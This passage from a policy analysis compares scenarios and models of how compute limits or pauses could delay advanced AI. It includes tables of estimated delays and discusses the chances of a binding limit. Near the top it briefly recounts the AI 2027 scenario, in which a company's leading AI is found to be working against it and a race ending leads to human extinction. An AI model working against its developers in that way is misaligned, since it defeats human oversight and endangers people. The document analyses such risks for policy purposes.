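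AI forecasters can't yet fill this gap reliably. They now match top humans on ordinary questions, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did much worse on conditional ones.

### Scenarios that change the constraint

A scenario can avoid some of these problems by describing two outcomes from the same starting point. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, which diverge in late 2027 when the leading American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it.

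In the race ending, the company keeps using that AI, builds superintelligence within months, and humanity eventually dies out. In the slowdown ending, the company stops using it and builds safer systems. It still reaches superintelligence in 2028, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

The slowdown therefore delays progress by months rather than years. It also provides little evidence about the effects of limiting compute, because the US government brings rival companies' chips under the leading project, so the company gains compute even as it gives up some speed for safety.

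*AI 2027* was an attempt at prediction, not a recommendation. When it came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written, so the two endings are best read as illustrations of how events could unfold.

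The scenario's dates are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, however, the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was five months ahead of the scenario.

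*AI 2040* is a recommendation. According to Astral Codex Ten, it describes an America that "makes only good choices" while other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart the US. Its ten-year delay is what its designers hope an agreement could achieve.

The AI Futures Project has also simulated its proposed compute shares with different start dates. The projections assume that the rule is imposed, but the group is not predicting that any government will do so. In the simulations, starting earlier delays the Automated Coder more but lengthens takeoff less.

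The table uses Gan's takeoff equation to estimate how large this trade-off might be. It applies his version of fixed shares and assumes the rule stays in place until takeoff ends. Asterisks here and in the final table mark figures calculated for this comparison, not published results.

| When the shares begin | Automated Coder | Length of takeoff | Delay to AI that outperforms top experts |
|---|---|---|---|
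| 12 months before the Automated Coder is due | 9.9 months late* | 22.3 months* | 14.2 months* |
| At the Automated Coder | On time | 30 months | 12 months |
| 6 months later | On time | 27.9 months* | 9.9 months* |
| 12 months later | On time | 24.5 months* | 6.5 months* |

Starting the slowdown a year early adds only about two months to the total delay, and most of that extra time comes before the Automated Coder. An early start is therefore hard to justify if most of the danger lies in takeoff. But it would also give officials practice and set a precedent for stricter rules, which the AI Futures Project considers advantages.

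### The chance of a binding limit

Few forecasts give an explicit probability that governments will impose a binding limit, and none in the earlier table does. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates include the possibility of a limit but do not estimate it separately. No current, widely cited survey or prediction-platform question seems to cover national pauses, compute caps and moratoria together.

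The clearest published figure is the 5–20% chance that Plan A's designers gave of that plan or something similar happening. Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate, so the range may be out of date. The range also covers only one ambitious kind of agreement. A short national pause or a cap on the largest training runs could happen without such an agreement, and is presumably more likely.

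A serious incident could quickly raise the odds of a slowdown. Jurkovic thinks lobbying Washington for a pause becomes promising if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months. He also thinks a pause could come without Congress, if the companies act on their own or if California passes a law or issues an executive order. He wants results within 6 to 12 months, which is too soon for most legislation.

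Better evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would also help. Much of the evidence that persuaded forecasters in November is redacted, and Mother Jones notes that evaluators' access still depends on company policy. If outside assessors could publish more, officials would have a stronger basis for a rule, and companies would find it harder to claim that nothing had changed.

Short timelines make a limit on compute seem more urgent, but leave less time to write the rule, pass it and train people to enforce it. If progress slows and the predictions for 2027 fail, officials will have more time but probably less support for a limit.

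Weak security makes slowing down less attractive. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back, thieves could steal the model or the methods behind it. Better security would make it easier to argue for a pause.

Financial losses could also turn the government against limits. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that the market fell so far in November that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. A president who reacts that strongly to a market fall may hesitate to support rules that reduce demand for AI chips.

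### Five cases on one baseline

The cases below use the earlier baseline, in which a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months and reaches a work-year after 28 months. In all of them, limits start immediately.

| Case | Delay to a work-year horizon | Range | Model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added limit | None | Arrival after 15–49 months* | Steady doubling of the horizon | The four-month doubling time continues |
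| One company delays training for six weeks | 2 weeks* | 0–6 weeks* | Leader and runner-up | The company leads by at least two weeks and loses a third of its progress during the delay |
| A year of national pacing | 6 months* | 1–12 months* | Steady doubling, at half speed for a year | No foreign developer takes the lead |
| Compute growth halved for three years | 18 months* | 9–18 months* | Proportional-growth model | Better methods depend on compute growth |
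| A verified three-year international pause | 36 months* | 8 months* to 10 years | One-off delay | Both countries comply, and neither builds up chips or methods |

The baseline range is wide because the recent pace may not last. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach a work-year in 49 months. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are advancing 1.9 times as fast as their own earlier trend. If the whole frontier moved 1.9 times as fast as the baseline, the horizon would reach a work-year in about 15 months.

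For the six-week delay, the range depends on how much of the company's work stops and how far it leads its rivals.

Under national pacing, the lower figure comes from the earlier example of a year-long stop during which chips accumulate. The upper figure assumes a complete stop with no catch-up. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so" if China doesn't slow down too.

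If compute growth halves, the horizon doubles 4.5 times in three years under the proportional rule, instead of nine times. Making up the difference at the old rate takes 18 months. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, and methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year despite the slowdown, the delay would be about nine months. AI that speeds up research could shorten the delay further, while diminishing returns to compute would lengthen it.

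The international pause has the widest range of delays because its effect depends heavily on what happens to chips. If both countries kept increasing compute fourfold a year during the pause and could use all of it when they restarted, their first new models could have 64 times today's training compute. The work-year would then arrive no more than about 17 months late. The delay must be at least eight months, because the pause lasts eight months longer than the baseline wait. The ten-year figure is the delay to superintelligence in Plan A, which keeps limits in place for much longer than three years.

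The choice of baseline affects the delays less than the arrival dates. If the horizon doubled every seven months, three years of halved compute growth would still delay the work-year horizon by 18 months. With the fastest baseline, the delay would be about 15 months, because AI would reach that horizon before the three years were over.

An international pause might also end early. In Gan's example, growing stocks of chips make cooperation unstable after about 19 months. If the agreement collapsed then, the delay would be at most that long, even if neither country had prepared to restart.
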